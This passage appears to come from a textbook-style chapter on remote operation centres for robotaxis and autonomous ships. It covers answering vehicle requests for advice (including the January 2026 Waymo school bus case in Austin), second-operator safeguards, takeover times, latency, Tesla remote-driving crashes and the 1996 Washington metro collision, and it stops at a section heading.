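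Where misses are much worse than false alarms and operators can't check whether an alarm is true, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already follow such a rule with their collision-avoidance system. The rule removes the temptation to guess, but it also makes it unclear why a person is needed. If the operator must always respond to a flood alarm by sending the car down another street, the car could do so itself and avoid the delay. The automatic response must then be safe even when the alarm is false, as most will be. Taking another street delays a passenger by a few minutes, but 999 needless emergency stops in traffic could easily do more harm than the floods.

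## Answering a vehicle's request for advice

A robotaxi could respond to a flood alarm by itself because its designers know what it should do in a flood. It requests advice when its software can't interpret a scene or find a way past it. The operator's answer may then determine what the car does.

### One request from start to finish

In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car approaches road works where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software can't tell which lane they close. The request goes through six steps:

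1. The car's software finds the scene ambiguous and sends a question. The car continues to drive or wait using the information it already has.
2. The centre's software assigns the question to a free operator certified for that type of request.
3. The operator sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected. The operator can also rewind the pictures to see how the scene developed.
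4. The operator indicates which lane is closed.
5. The car's software compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, and uses, delays or rejects it.
6. The car steers and brakes, and the operator returns to the pool.

The drawing in step 3 can mislead operators because it shows the software's interpretation of the scene. If the software has missed a cone, the drawing will omit it too, and only the camera pictures can reveal it. An operator who answers from the drawing alone is misusing automation in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. After step 6, the operator may be busy with another car before the first one has finished its manoeuvre, and may never learn of a mistake unless somebody reviews the case.

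Transmission takes little of this time. Motional told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from car to operator and 80 milliseconds to travel back. The operator's reading and thinking take much longer, and a cyclist can easily enter the path in the meantime.

### Questions, approvals and drawn paths

| Request | What the operator supplies | What the car can check for itself |
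|---|---|---|
| **Yes-or-no or multiple-choice question** | A fact about the scene | Often very little, since it asked because it was unsure |
| **Approval of a proposed path** | Permission to carry out the car's plan | Obstacles in the path, but not a rule or sign it has misread |
| **Path drawn by the operator** | A new route | Obstacles and changes since the operator looked, but not whether the route makes sense |

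Waymo's operators can also influence the route without drawing one, by marking a lane as closed or asking the car to use a particular lane. According to a company statement quoted by The Autopian in *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention When Needed Feels Needlessly Alarmist*, the cars' requests are often multiple-choice questions.

An operator's answer to a question can set a car in motion, as a drawn path can, and the car may have less evidence with which to catch a mistake in the answer. Drawing a path seems the most powerful of the three because it looks most like driving. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a case of advice about movement, in which an operator called the emergency services after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, and later gave the stopped car directions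 to the kerb.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms (hinged stop signs) were extended on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes each way and no central barrier, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

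The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from video. An empty Waymo car travelling east was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, this time in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car. An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

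Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars had stopped for a bus and then moved off again because the software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. A software release of August 2025 had introduced this behaviour by changing how the cars predicted what others would do. Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November, eight weeks before the January event on East Oltorf Street. The cars in the recall report drove on without an operator's input, whereas the car on East Oltorf Street drove on after an operator's answer.

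Some accounts of the January event claim more than the evidence supports. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), is not yet supported because the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its question, but the NTSB says only that they passed before it did so.

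The later findings concern the recall more than the operator. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November. NHTSA wants to know why most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). NHTSA kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents involved an operator's answer.

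The NTSB's investigation began in January 2026 and was still open in November. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the start and warned against guessing its conclusions.

### Why did the operator answer "No"?

Nobody outside the investigation knows why the error happened. The table lists some possible reasons and the records that would help to test them. A centre could use the same list after an error of its own.

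| Possible reason | What the published facts suggest | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **An old picture** | Waymo's median delay from its US centres is about 150 milliseconds, too short to matter with a stationary bus, but this connection may have been worse | The connection log |
| **A poor or blocked view** | The light was good, but three vehicles had just passed between the car and the bus | A recording of the operator's screen |
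| **A misread question** | The wording asks two things at once, whether this is a school bus and whether its signals are active | An interview, and other operators' answers to the same question |
| **Misleading traffic** | Four vehicles had passed the bus before the answer, which could suggest that its signals were off | An interview, and what the operator replayed |
| **Not knowing the rule** | The question was about the bus's signals, so a correct answer did not require knowing the law | Training and test records |
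| **A slip or haste** | Nothing published | The time between opening the request and answering |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the operator held a US driving licence. Waymo's operators with only foreign licences work in the Philippines, so an operator in Michigan probably had a US one. Having a licence wouldn't rule out most of the other reasons.

### Can a machine misuse a person?

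From what is known outside the investigation, the operator did not rely too much on automation. That conclusion could change if it emerged, for instance, that the screen showed a drawing of the bus without active signals and the operator believed it. On the present evidence, the car relied too much on the operator. The two-by-two table for operators' decisions can include this error if the roles are reversed.

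| | Car follows the answer | Car rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator is right** | Appropriate: the car passes a bus whose signals are off | Counterpart of disuse: the car keeps blocking the lane |
| **Operator is wrong** | Counterpart of misuse: the car passes extended stop arms | Appropriate: the car waits for a cyclist in the suggested path |

A centre can measure these errors in the same way as an operator's, by tracking how often cars follow wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. Calibrated trust also applies to cars. A car could give less weight to an answer when its cameras are dirty, or when operators often get that type of question wrong.

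But Parasuraman and Riley explained misuse by people's workload, trust and biases, and that explanation doesn't apply to a car. A car that follows a wrong answer is applying a rule that engineers wrote or trained into it, so the remedy is to change the rule. Saying that the car "misused" its operator would also draw attention away from the people who allowed a one-word answer to release it. "Overreliance on the operator" is a clearer name. If designers knew that operators sometimes slip and provided no protection against those slips, the case comes close to abuse, but the NTSB has not yet described what protection existed.

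The newsletter Changing Lanes defends the arrangement on the grounds that an uncertain car gets information from a source it treats as trustworthy, then makes a better decision for which it remains responsible. This describes most requests fairly, and asking would be pointless if the car could never act on the answer. However, being responsible for the decision doesn't help the car detect a wrong answer.

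### What a car can and cannot reject

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Motional gave the example of an object in the planned path, and Waymo described a cyclist about to enter the path. Zoox went further and wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

The assurance is believable for obstacles, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist the operator missed. But the car requests advice on whether a bus's signals are active because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it can reject a wrong answer only by giving more weight to that same evidence. The same problem arises with a police officer's gesture, a temporary sign, or cones that could close either of two lanes.

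Detecting obstacles is also a poor substitute for obeying the school bus rule, because the rule protects children whom nobody can see yet. Waymo said in its recall report that the cars' sensors still worked fully while they drove past buses, so they could have braked for a child. But braking can come too late, as it did in the Santa Monica collision. The girl ran into the road from between stopped vehicles, and the car hit her even though, by Waymo's account in Shepardson's report, it had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. No school bus was involved, and the NTSB's preliminary account mentions no advice before the impact, but a child crossing in front of a bus can appear just as suddenly.

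Waymo's assurance was narrower than Zoox's. Waymo told the senator that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe *path suggestions*, and the answer in Austin was not a path. The event therefore doesn't disprove that statement, but it does show that a wrong answer can lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. In its letter, dated five weeks after the event, Waymo declined to discuss crashes, disengagements or near-misses to which remote assistance had contributed, saying the information was confidential.

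A centre can test an assurance that cars will reject wrong advice by giving simulated cars deliberately wrong answers to every type of request and counting how many they reject. It needs to count each type separately, because a car that rejects 99 per cent of paths that run through obstacles may still accept every wrong answer about a school bus.

### Designing the question

When the car can't catch a wrong answer, the centre has to make wrong answers less likely. The safeguards below prevent different errors. The comparison is based on reasoning, because no published account of the Austin event includes a test of these safeguards.

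| Safeguard | Errors it can prevent | Errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral, single questions** | Misunderstandings and leading suggestions | Mistakes caused by a poor view | Time to write and test them |
| **Live video with replay** | Mistakes caused by a single misleading picture | Mistakes when the view stays poor | A few more seconds per answer |
| **A "cannot tell" answer** | Guesses | Confident mistakes | Longer waits |
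| **A second operator** | Individual slips | Mistakes that both operators make | Staff time and longer waits |

The question in Austin could have been split into two, each with neutral choices. The first could be what kind of vehicle is ahead, and the second whether its stop arm is out, folded or not visible. The operator would report what they see, and the software would apply the traffic rule. With the original wording, "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the operator couldn't see any signals, and the car would treat all three alike.

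Operators need live video to judge flashing lights because a still picture can catch them between flashes. Waymo's operators already have live pictures and replay. A centre can also replay the last few seconds automatically before it accepts an answer that will set the car moving. This would also help if a passing lorry had hidden the bus.

If an operator answers "cannot tell", the car should keep waiting while it looks for a better view or the centre finds someone else to look. Waiting does little harm at a school bus, where the car ought to be waiting anyway if the signals are on, but it does more if the car is blocking an ambulance. Operators will use the answer only if reviewers count it as correct when the view was poor, and pressure to answer quickly would discourage them from using it.

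### What a second opinion is worth

A second operator makes most sense when a wrong "go" does far more harm than a wrong "wait". Suppose cars send 10,000 questions about school buses whose signals are active. The view is clear in 9,800 cases, and an operator wrongly answers "No" in 1 per cent of them. In the other 200, the view is so poor that the operator is wrong half the time. One operator then makes 98 + 100 = 198 mistakes, an error rate of about 2 per cent.

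If two operators had to answer "No" before the car moved, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in about four cases in 10,000. But their mistakes would be related, because they see the same pictures. The second operator would catch all but about one of the 98 mistakes made with a clear view, and only half of the 100 made with a poor view.

| | Wrong "go" with a clear view | Wrong "go" with a poor view | Total |
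|---|---|---|---|
| **One operator** | 98 | 100 | 198 |
| **Two operators, same pictures** | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| **One operator who can answer "cannot tell"** | 98 | 20 | 118 |
| **Two operators who can answer "cannot tell"** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With a second operator, 51 mistakes therefore remain, not four. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it depends on two people guessing independently when they look at the same bad picture. If a reflection misled both of them in the same way every time, all 100 poor-view mistakes would remain.

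The last two rows assume that operators with a poor view answer "cannot tell" 80 per cent of the time and guess the rest of the time. Allowing that answer removes many of the mistakes that a second opinion misses, so the two safeguards work much better together than either does alone. A centre that can afford only one should find out whether most of its wrong answers come from slips or from poor views.

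A second opinion is worth getting if

$$e \times s \times L > c$$

where $e$ is the probability that the first operator's "go" is wrong, $s$ is the share of such mistakes that a second operator would catch, $L$ is the loss from a wrong "go", and $c$ is the cost of the second look, including the car's extra wait. Suppose the cars also ask about 10,000 buses whose signals are off, and that the first operator correctly answers "No" to all of them. Then $e$ is 198 out of 10,198, or 1.9 per cent, and $s$ is 147 out of 198, or 74 per cent.

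| How the operators' mistakes are related | Share caught | Second look worthwhile if a wrong "go" costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated** | 98% | 53 times the second look |
| **Same poor view, independent guesses** | 74% | 69 times |
| **Same poor view, same mistake** | 49% | 105 times |

Passing a school bus illegally is probably bad enough to meet all three thresholds, but choosing the wrong side of a parked van on an empty street probably isn't.

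The car's evidence can show when a second opinion is most useful. If the software calculates that the signals are nine times as likely to be on as off, a "No" from the operator is wrong about 15 per cent of the time. A second look at the same pictures is then worthwhile if a wrong "go" would be more than about nine times as bad as having to look again. A centre could therefore require a second look whenever an operator's answer contradicts the one the software rates most likely. The published facts about the Austin case don't include the software's confidence, only that the car had stopped for the bus before it asked.

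When two operators answer the same request, the second shouldn't see the first one's answer, and the car should keep waiting if they disagree. A second opinion doesn't suit every request. A car standing on a railway crossing may not have time for one, and a surge of requests would make both cars and operators wait longer.

If both operators would have the same poor view, the centre needs another source of evidence. Koopman points out that Waymo could have used school bus tracking software to keep its cars away from buses. School Bus Fleet reports that another product lets buses send warnings to approaching drivers. A car that received such a warning directly could use it to reject a wrong "No", because the warning wouldn't depend on the car's cameras.

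## Taking control of a vehicle from a distance

Advice is useful only if the vehicle can act on it. A robotaxi stuck on a grass verge may reject every path an operator suggests, and a ship in a crowded channel may need someone to choose its course and speed minute by minute. The operator then has to take control, which is the clearest case of what Parasuraman and Riley call use.

### From noticing to handing back

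*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) derives the steps of a takeover from expert interviews. The vehicle notifies the centre while it brings itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. An operator connects, studies the situation and chooses whether to advise the vehicle or drive it. Once the vehicle can drive itself again, the operator hands back control, monitors its driving and disconnects.

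There is no agreed way for the operator to gain authority over the vehicle. At Tesla, the car's software has to grant access. The draft international code for autonomous ships requires nearly the opposite, that a person be able to override the navigation system at all times (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge*). Both rules make sense for their vehicles. A stopped car can safely deny access to a hasty operator, but if a ship is heading for a collision because its software has misjudged the traffic, the software should not be able to keep anyone from taking control.

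A remote operator can take control of a ship without steering it. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes between strategic control, in which operators give instructions to the whole fleet; tactical control, in which they influence the decisions of one ship's automation; and direct control of the ship's functions. Porathe doubts that operators who lost their ship-handling skills long ago could manage a fully manual mode. Setting a heading and speed, or dragging points on a chart, might be safer. For emergencies, Porathe suggests a joystick with a button that suspends the automation.

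Christensen and colleagues built a gradual version for a small research vessel. The force that the vessel applies is

$$\text{force} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{software's command} + (0.5 + 0.5\alpha) \times \text{operator's command}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, the software steers, but the joystick already has half its full effect, so the operator can act at once. As $\alpha$ rises to 1, the software's share of control falls to zero. If the connection fails during the transition, the vessel returns to automatic control.

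Handing control back needs as much care as taking it, because the operator and the vehicle can each be waiting for the other to act. The vehicle should confirm that it has accepted control before the operator lets go. The operator should then keep watching until the vehicle has passed the situation it couldn't handle, which is the easiest step to skip in a busy centre.

### How long does a takeover take?

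According to Porathe, whether operators need "six seconds or six minutes" depends on how complex the situation is and how closely they were following it. The experimental evidence supports this but leaves large gaps.

Drivers inside a car are the best-studied group. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been busy with another task. These times are a poor guide for remote operation centres, because a driver in the car can feel it move and look out of the window, while a remote operator may not know which city the car is in until the video appears.

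Takeover times are longer for ships. Christensen and colleagues cite first experiments on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova and colleagues, 2024), which suggest that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. They also cite a survey about merchant ships (Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), in which estimates of the time needed to respond and regain situation awareness, including the walk to the controls, were in the order of minutes. Such estimates are weaker evidence than a timed experiment.

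In a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues (2024), operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. Having 20 rather than 60 seconds to respond materially affected the takeover, and operators did worse without decision support. A centre that tests its operators on one vessel with a minute's warning will therefore overestimate how well they will perform on a shift with three.

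A takeover test that starts with a loud alarm also does not measure how long the operator takes to notice a problem. That delay caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

A ship may have enough time for a 20-second takeover, and its time budget should show this in advance. Remote takeovers of cars normally begin at a standstill because a car at speed doesn't have that much time.

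### How well people drive remotely

Taking over quickly helps little if the operator then drives badly. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied people learning to drive remotely for Vay, a car-sharing company in Las Vegas. Hans works for Vay. The remote drivers had three screens, a steering wheel, pedals and traffic sounds from microphones on the car. They drove only in daylight, without rain, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

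A safety driver sat in the car and could override the trainee. Over 14,292 km, safety drivers corrected 25 trainees 183 times for errors the trainees themselves made, or about once every 78 km. Most errors were fairly mild, such as failing to stop at a stop sign, and only two carried a significant chance of damage. Corrections fell steeply over each trainee's first 400 km or so and then levelled off.

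Practice probably explains most, but perhaps not all, of this improvement. The distances driven at each stage suggest that some trainees left before reaching 800 km, and the weaker ones may have left first. Safety drivers may also have intervened less as they came to trust a trainee, which would make the trainee look better even if their driving had not changed.

Braking was the hardest skill. In a separate set of 558 harsh braking events, many drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, and 89 per cent of those late stops began at more than 12 mph. Drivers said braking was difficult because they lacked physical feedback and had trouble judging distance and speed on a screen. Some learned to line up a displayed stopping distance with the line on the road.

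The learning curve is a problem for a centre that uses remote driving only for rescues. If each rescue covers 50 metres, an operator would need 8,000 rescues to drive 400 km. However long they work there, operators will remain beginners unless they get other practice.

### What the companies allow

In 2026, the seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey disclosed the following about remote driving, one-way latency and failed connections. The latency figures come partly from follow-up correspondence with his office.

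| | Remote driving | One-way latency | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tesla** | Takeover at 2 mph or less, then up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not stated |
| **Waymo** | None, apart from a 2 mph tool for reaching the hard shoulder | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Car can drive on to a suitable place and pull over |
| **Aurora** | None | Not disclosed | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
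| **May Mobility** | None | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Not stated |
| **Motional** | None | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Car moves to a safe position and stops |
| **Nuro** | None | 200 ms | Car comes to a safe state |
| **Zoox** | None | Worst case 333 ms | Car can pull over by itself |

Tesla is the only company whose operators drive cars in live service, so it has the most need to know its latency, but it disclosed no figure. It told the senator that its system checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. Its letter gives two slightly different starting conditions, a speed of 2 mph or less in one place and a stationary car in another.

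Waymo's tool lets a remote operator move a stopped car a short distance, but only at fixed steering angles, so the operator can't really steer. As of February 2026, it had not been used outside training.

Aurora also rules out remote driving on security grounds, because an intruder can't use a remote steering or braking function that the truck doesn't have. Tesla argues that a remote operator can move a badly placed car before an employee or police officer could reach it. Both arguments are sound. Which is better depends on how often vehicles stop in dangerous places, and neither company has published that figure.

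### Latency

Latency is the delay in carrying information between vehicle and centre. It affects remote driving twice, because the operator sees an old picture and the vehicle then receives an old command. The operator's reaction time comes in between:

$$\text{distance covered} = \text{speed} \times (\text{picture delay} + \text{reaction time} + \text{command delay})$$

The table assumes a delay of 250 ms each way, a reaction time of one second and moderate braking of 3 m/s².

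| Speed | Covered in 250 ms | In 500 ms (both ways) | With reaction time | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 mph** | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 1.5 m |
| **10 mph** | 1.1 m | 2.2 m | 6.7 m | 10 m |
| **65 mph** | 7.3 m | 14.5 m | 44 m | 184 m |

The video delay hardly matters at 2 mph, but at 65 mph the car has moved more than its own length before the picture reaches the operator.

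Network figures can understate the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that a test vehicle could take up to 750 ms to follow a steering command, largely because of its steering system. It concluded that the vehicle was safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit information, so its figures may leave out other delays between the camera and the operator's eye. A centre should measure the whole delay, for example by filming a clock through the vehicle's camera and comparing the image with the clock in the control room.

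Delays also differ by direction and vary over time. On a one-tenth-scale car, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured about 100 ms to the vehicle and 300 ms back, much like Motional's figures. Real networks lose data and change in capacity, so a driver who has adapted to one delay may suddenly face another. May Mobility's worst-case latency is roughly four times its usual latency, and a median such as Waymo's doesn't show such peaks.

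### Is 300 milliseconds dangerous?

The senator's report warns that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, whose title says that teleoperation may solve problems of automated driving but that "latency matters". The general point is well supported. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) refers to several studies in which latency affected remote driving. But the senator's report doesn't specify a speed or driving task for the 300 ms figure, and a car travels 32 times as far in that time at 65 mph as at 2 mph. The figure is better treated as a warning than as a limit between safe and unsafe systems.

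The effect of delay on remote driving doesn't carry over directly to remote advice, because driving requires continuous correction. An operator who sees the car drift left steers right, sees no change because of the delay, and steers further right. When both corrections take effect, the car swings too far and the operator has to correct again. An operator who only tells the car which lane is closed doesn't make this series of corrections. The car steers with its own sensors, which have almost no delay, and can check the advice against what they currently detect.

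The senator's report acknowledges that no research has identified a latency at which advice becomes dangerous. The operator's thinking time matters more than latency. If an operator takes eight seconds to reply, cutting the latency from 250 to 150 ms makes the answer arrive only about 1 per cent sooner. A centre can guard against outdated answers by giving each one an expiry time. May Mobility's system already rejects expired commands, although the company doesn't say how soon they expire.

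### Crashes under remote driving

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes from Tesla's own reports to the regulator:

- **July 2025:** a car would not move forward. The operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- **January 2026:** an operator took over after a request for help with navigation and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.
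- **May 2026:** an operator was helping a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

The first two Tesla crashes with a remote operator driving happened in Austin with a safety monitor aboard but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) counted five such crashes by 24 November. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 described a crash with a remote operator driving.

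It is hard to judge from these counts how risky a remote rescue is, because Tesla hasn't disclosed how many its operators attempt. Five crashes in 100 rescues would be alarming, while five in 10,000 might be acceptable. Successful rescues produce no crash reports, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision is true by definition. The absence of such crashes at Waymo and Zoox is unsurprising, since their operators don't drive.

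In the three crashes Electrek describes, the cars were within Tesla's 10 mph cap, which probably limited the damage but did not prevent the collisions. Latency is unlikely to explain the Houston crash, because a car at 2 mph travels less than half a metre during a half-second delay. The operator apparently didn't know that the stump was there. A faster connection would not have helped the operator see it, but a person standing beside the car might have seen it.

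### When the connection fails

A remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection has lost its driver, unlike one that was only receiving advice, so it must detect the loss and respond. If it waits half a second for a signal and then brakes at 3 m/s², it stops in less than 6 metres from 10 mph but needs 155 metres from 65 mph, with nobody steering unless its own software takes over. This may be the best argument for a low speed cap, and it applies however skilled the operator is.

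Returning control to the software when the connection fails can also be dangerous. People often take control because the software can't handle a situation, so a lost connection may return the vehicle to the software in that same situation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical but realistic case. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship will hit another vessel, just as the connection fails. The ship switches to autonomous operation, but its software can't classify the obstacle in time. The other vessel's crew expects the ship to follow the collision rules and realises too late that it won't.

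Before an operator takes control, the centre should decide what the vehicle will do if the connection fails and show that plan on the operator's screen. For a ship, the plan might be to hold position or to follow a short, clear course that the operator has already approved. Testers should cut the connection during a manoeuvre as well as before it starts.

### When stopping is the danger

Stopping a vehicle doesn't always make it safe. A car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, and a ship in a narrow channel will drift once its engines stop.

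A safe state for one part of a vehicle can endanger the whole, as when the generators of the *Viking Sky* shut down in a storm. According to Porathe, who relies on an interim investigation report, the shutdown was automatic and meant to protect the generators. Nobody could postpone it, although sheltered water was only about half an hour away. Porathe would have given the crew a button to defer the shutdown and accept the risk to the engines. A remote operator needs the same choice, and enough information about the weather and the shore to make it.

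Christensen and colleagues propose a short manoeuvre that keeps the vessel safe until an operator is ready. Their software draws up to 15 short paths on the camera image, each over open water. An AI model that interprets images chooses one, and the vessel follows it at one knot. If the model is uncertain, the vessel holds position. The operator can override the system with the joystick at any time.

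The models were tested on 40 harbour scenes with diving flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. Those that answered in under ten seconds achieved most of the scene understanding of slower models. In simulated movements near fires, the models' paths took the vessel further from the danger than paths based on simple rules that ignored what the objects were. At one knot, the vessel travels about 10 metres during a 20-second takeover, so there is time to correct even a mediocre choice.

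The evidence comes from a small vessel starting from rest in a sheltered harbour, with fires and signs added to the scenes using an image editor. The vessel holds position if the model returns no answer, which could be the wrong choice beside a burning boat. The idea is promising but untested for a large ship at sea.

### Waiting, advising, driving or sending someone

The best response depends on how dangerous it is for the vehicle to stay where it is and how likely each response is to cause a crash. For each option, a centre can estimate

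$$\text{expected loss} = rT + pL$$

where $r$ is the loss for each minute the vehicle stands still, $T$ is how many minutes the option takes, $p$ is the probability that it causes a crash, and $L$ is the loss from that crash. In this invented example, an unloading lorry blocks a car. A crash costs 1,000, and standing still costs 1 a minute on a quiet street or 20 a minute in a live lane.

| | Minutes | Chance of a crash | Loss on a quiet street | Loss in a live lane |
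|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait for the lorry to leave** | 4 | 0% | **4** | 80 |
| **Advise** | 1 | 0.5% | 6 | **25** |
| **Drive remotely** | 3 | 5% | 53 | 110 |
| **Send a person** | 30 | 0.5% | 35 | 605 |

The operator should wait if the car is on the quiet street and suggest a way round if it is in the live lane. Remote driving is never the best of the four options here, but waiting and suggesting a way round aren't always possible. If the lorry has broken down and the car rejects all advice, the operator should send a person to the car on the quiet street, but drive it remotely out of the live lane. With these numbers, remote driving becomes better than sending a person once standing still costs more than about 1.7 a minute.

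The Houston car was on a dead-end residential street, where waiting for a staff member would probably have done little harm. By this reasoning, sending someone was the better choice unless remote driving was much less risky than the example assumes.

Managers should turn these sums into instructions:

1. **Wait** if the vehicle is safe where it is and the obstacle is likely to clear soon.
2. **Advise** if waiting would cost more and the vehicle can carry out the advice itself.
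3. **Drive remotely** only if advice has failed and staying put is more dangerous than moving. The operator must be able to see the whole stopping distance, about 10 metres at 10 mph, including the ground, and the vehicle must stop safely if the connection fails.
4. **Send a person** in all other cases, and call the emergency services at once if the vehicle is endangering anyone.

The last instruction needs a separate risk estimate, because a staff member who walks up to a car on a fast road may be in more danger than the passengers.

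## Abuse: automating without regard for the operator

Instructions on when to wait, advise or take control are useful only if operators are free to follow them. One snowy night in 1996, controllers at the Washington metro wanted to let train operators drive by hand, but their managers had forbidden it to protect the trains' wheels. Parasuraman and Riley used the collision that followed as an example of abuse, which means automating functions, or deploying automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance.

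### A ban on manual driving

Metro trains normally drove themselves. An operator in the cab watched over each train, while controllers in a central room set speed limits and talked to the operators by radio. For about 20 years, the controllers had let operators drive manually in bad weather. Operators also drove manually one day a week for practice and on the first trip each morning, in case night workers had left something on the track.

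The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) reports that an unusual number of trains developed flat spots on their wheels in mid-November 1995, and that some evidence pointed to manual driving. On 17 November, engineers began planning tests to find the cause, and the control centre's superintendent told controllers to allow manual driving only in an emergency. Three days later, a memorandum ended the weekly practice and the manual first trip.

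Managers had tested automatic driving in bad weather only in a few undocumented trials. The metro's general manager, its head of safety and an instructor who trained operators learned of the new policy only after it took effect.

Nobody checked whether the ban worked, either. Trains overran station platforms 14 times in the 17 days before the notice, nine times on the first day after it, and 85 times in December. Wheel flats rose from 82 in the six weeks before the ban to 92 in the six weeks after. Other factors may have contributed to both increases, but managers had good reason to review the ban.

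### Who could have stopped the train?

Snow began to fall on the evening of 6 January 1996, and soon after 10 pm trains were sliding past platforms. One controller said he asked the superintendent several times to allow manual driving, and that the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent didn't remember the requests, but said he would have refused because he had orders.

Train T-111 overran one station completely and the next, Rockville, by one car. A controller told its operator to open the doors of the three cars still at the platform. Because the front car was outside the station's track circuit, the train lost its 59 mph speed limit and defaulted to a limit of 75 mph. The operator reported the higher limit when the train was going about 45 mph, and called again when it reached 75. The controller told him to stay in automatic mode.

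Train T-111 started braking 860 metres before its stopping point at Shady Grove, the end of the line. In later NTSB tests on wetted rails, an identical train needed between about 1,020 and 1,400 metres to stop from 75 mph. T-111 slid past the platform and hit an empty standby train at 22 to 29 mph. The crash killed the operator, but neither of the two passengers was hurt.

| Person | What they could have done | Why they didn't |
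|---|---|---|
| **Train operator** | Stop the train | He had driven trains for two months, and the controller had told him to carry on |
| **Controller** | Order the operator to stop and drive manually | He did not think he had an emergency that justified overruling the ban |
| **Superintendent** | Allow manual driving when the controllers asked | His own managers had told him not to |
| **Senior managers** | Test the policy first, and keep standby trains off the arrival track | They trusted the automatic system, and gave the order about standby trains only orally |

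The controller told investigators that stepping in would have "put my job on the line". But fear was not the only reason the controllers failed to act. They had asked for manual driving in general, yet they did not ask for it for T-111 after its operator reported 75 mph. The NTSB thought they had not recognised how dangerous the situation was, partly because their training was inadequate. It also found that the metro's rigid management would have kept them from acting even if they had recognised the danger. They were responsible for the trains' daily operation but had neither the authority nor the procedures to do the job properly.

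The ban also exposed an old design fault. The signalling system was designed for trains that could always slow by at least 1.65 mph per second, but the specification for their anti-slide brakes allowed as little as 0.88 on slippery rails. Operators who drove by hand in bad weather had been making up for this for about 20 years, apparently without anyone realising. Before automating a task, managers should find out which problems people have been quietly solving while doing it. The same applies before a remote operation centre stops sending operators a certain type of request.

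The managers had some reason to trust the automatic system. People had caused most of the metro's accidents, and its only earlier fatal crash, in 1982, involved a train in manual mode. However, operators usually drove by hand in bad weather, so the automatic system's good record came mostly from easier conditions and was weak evidence of how it would brake in snow.

### Four forms of abuse in a remote operation centre

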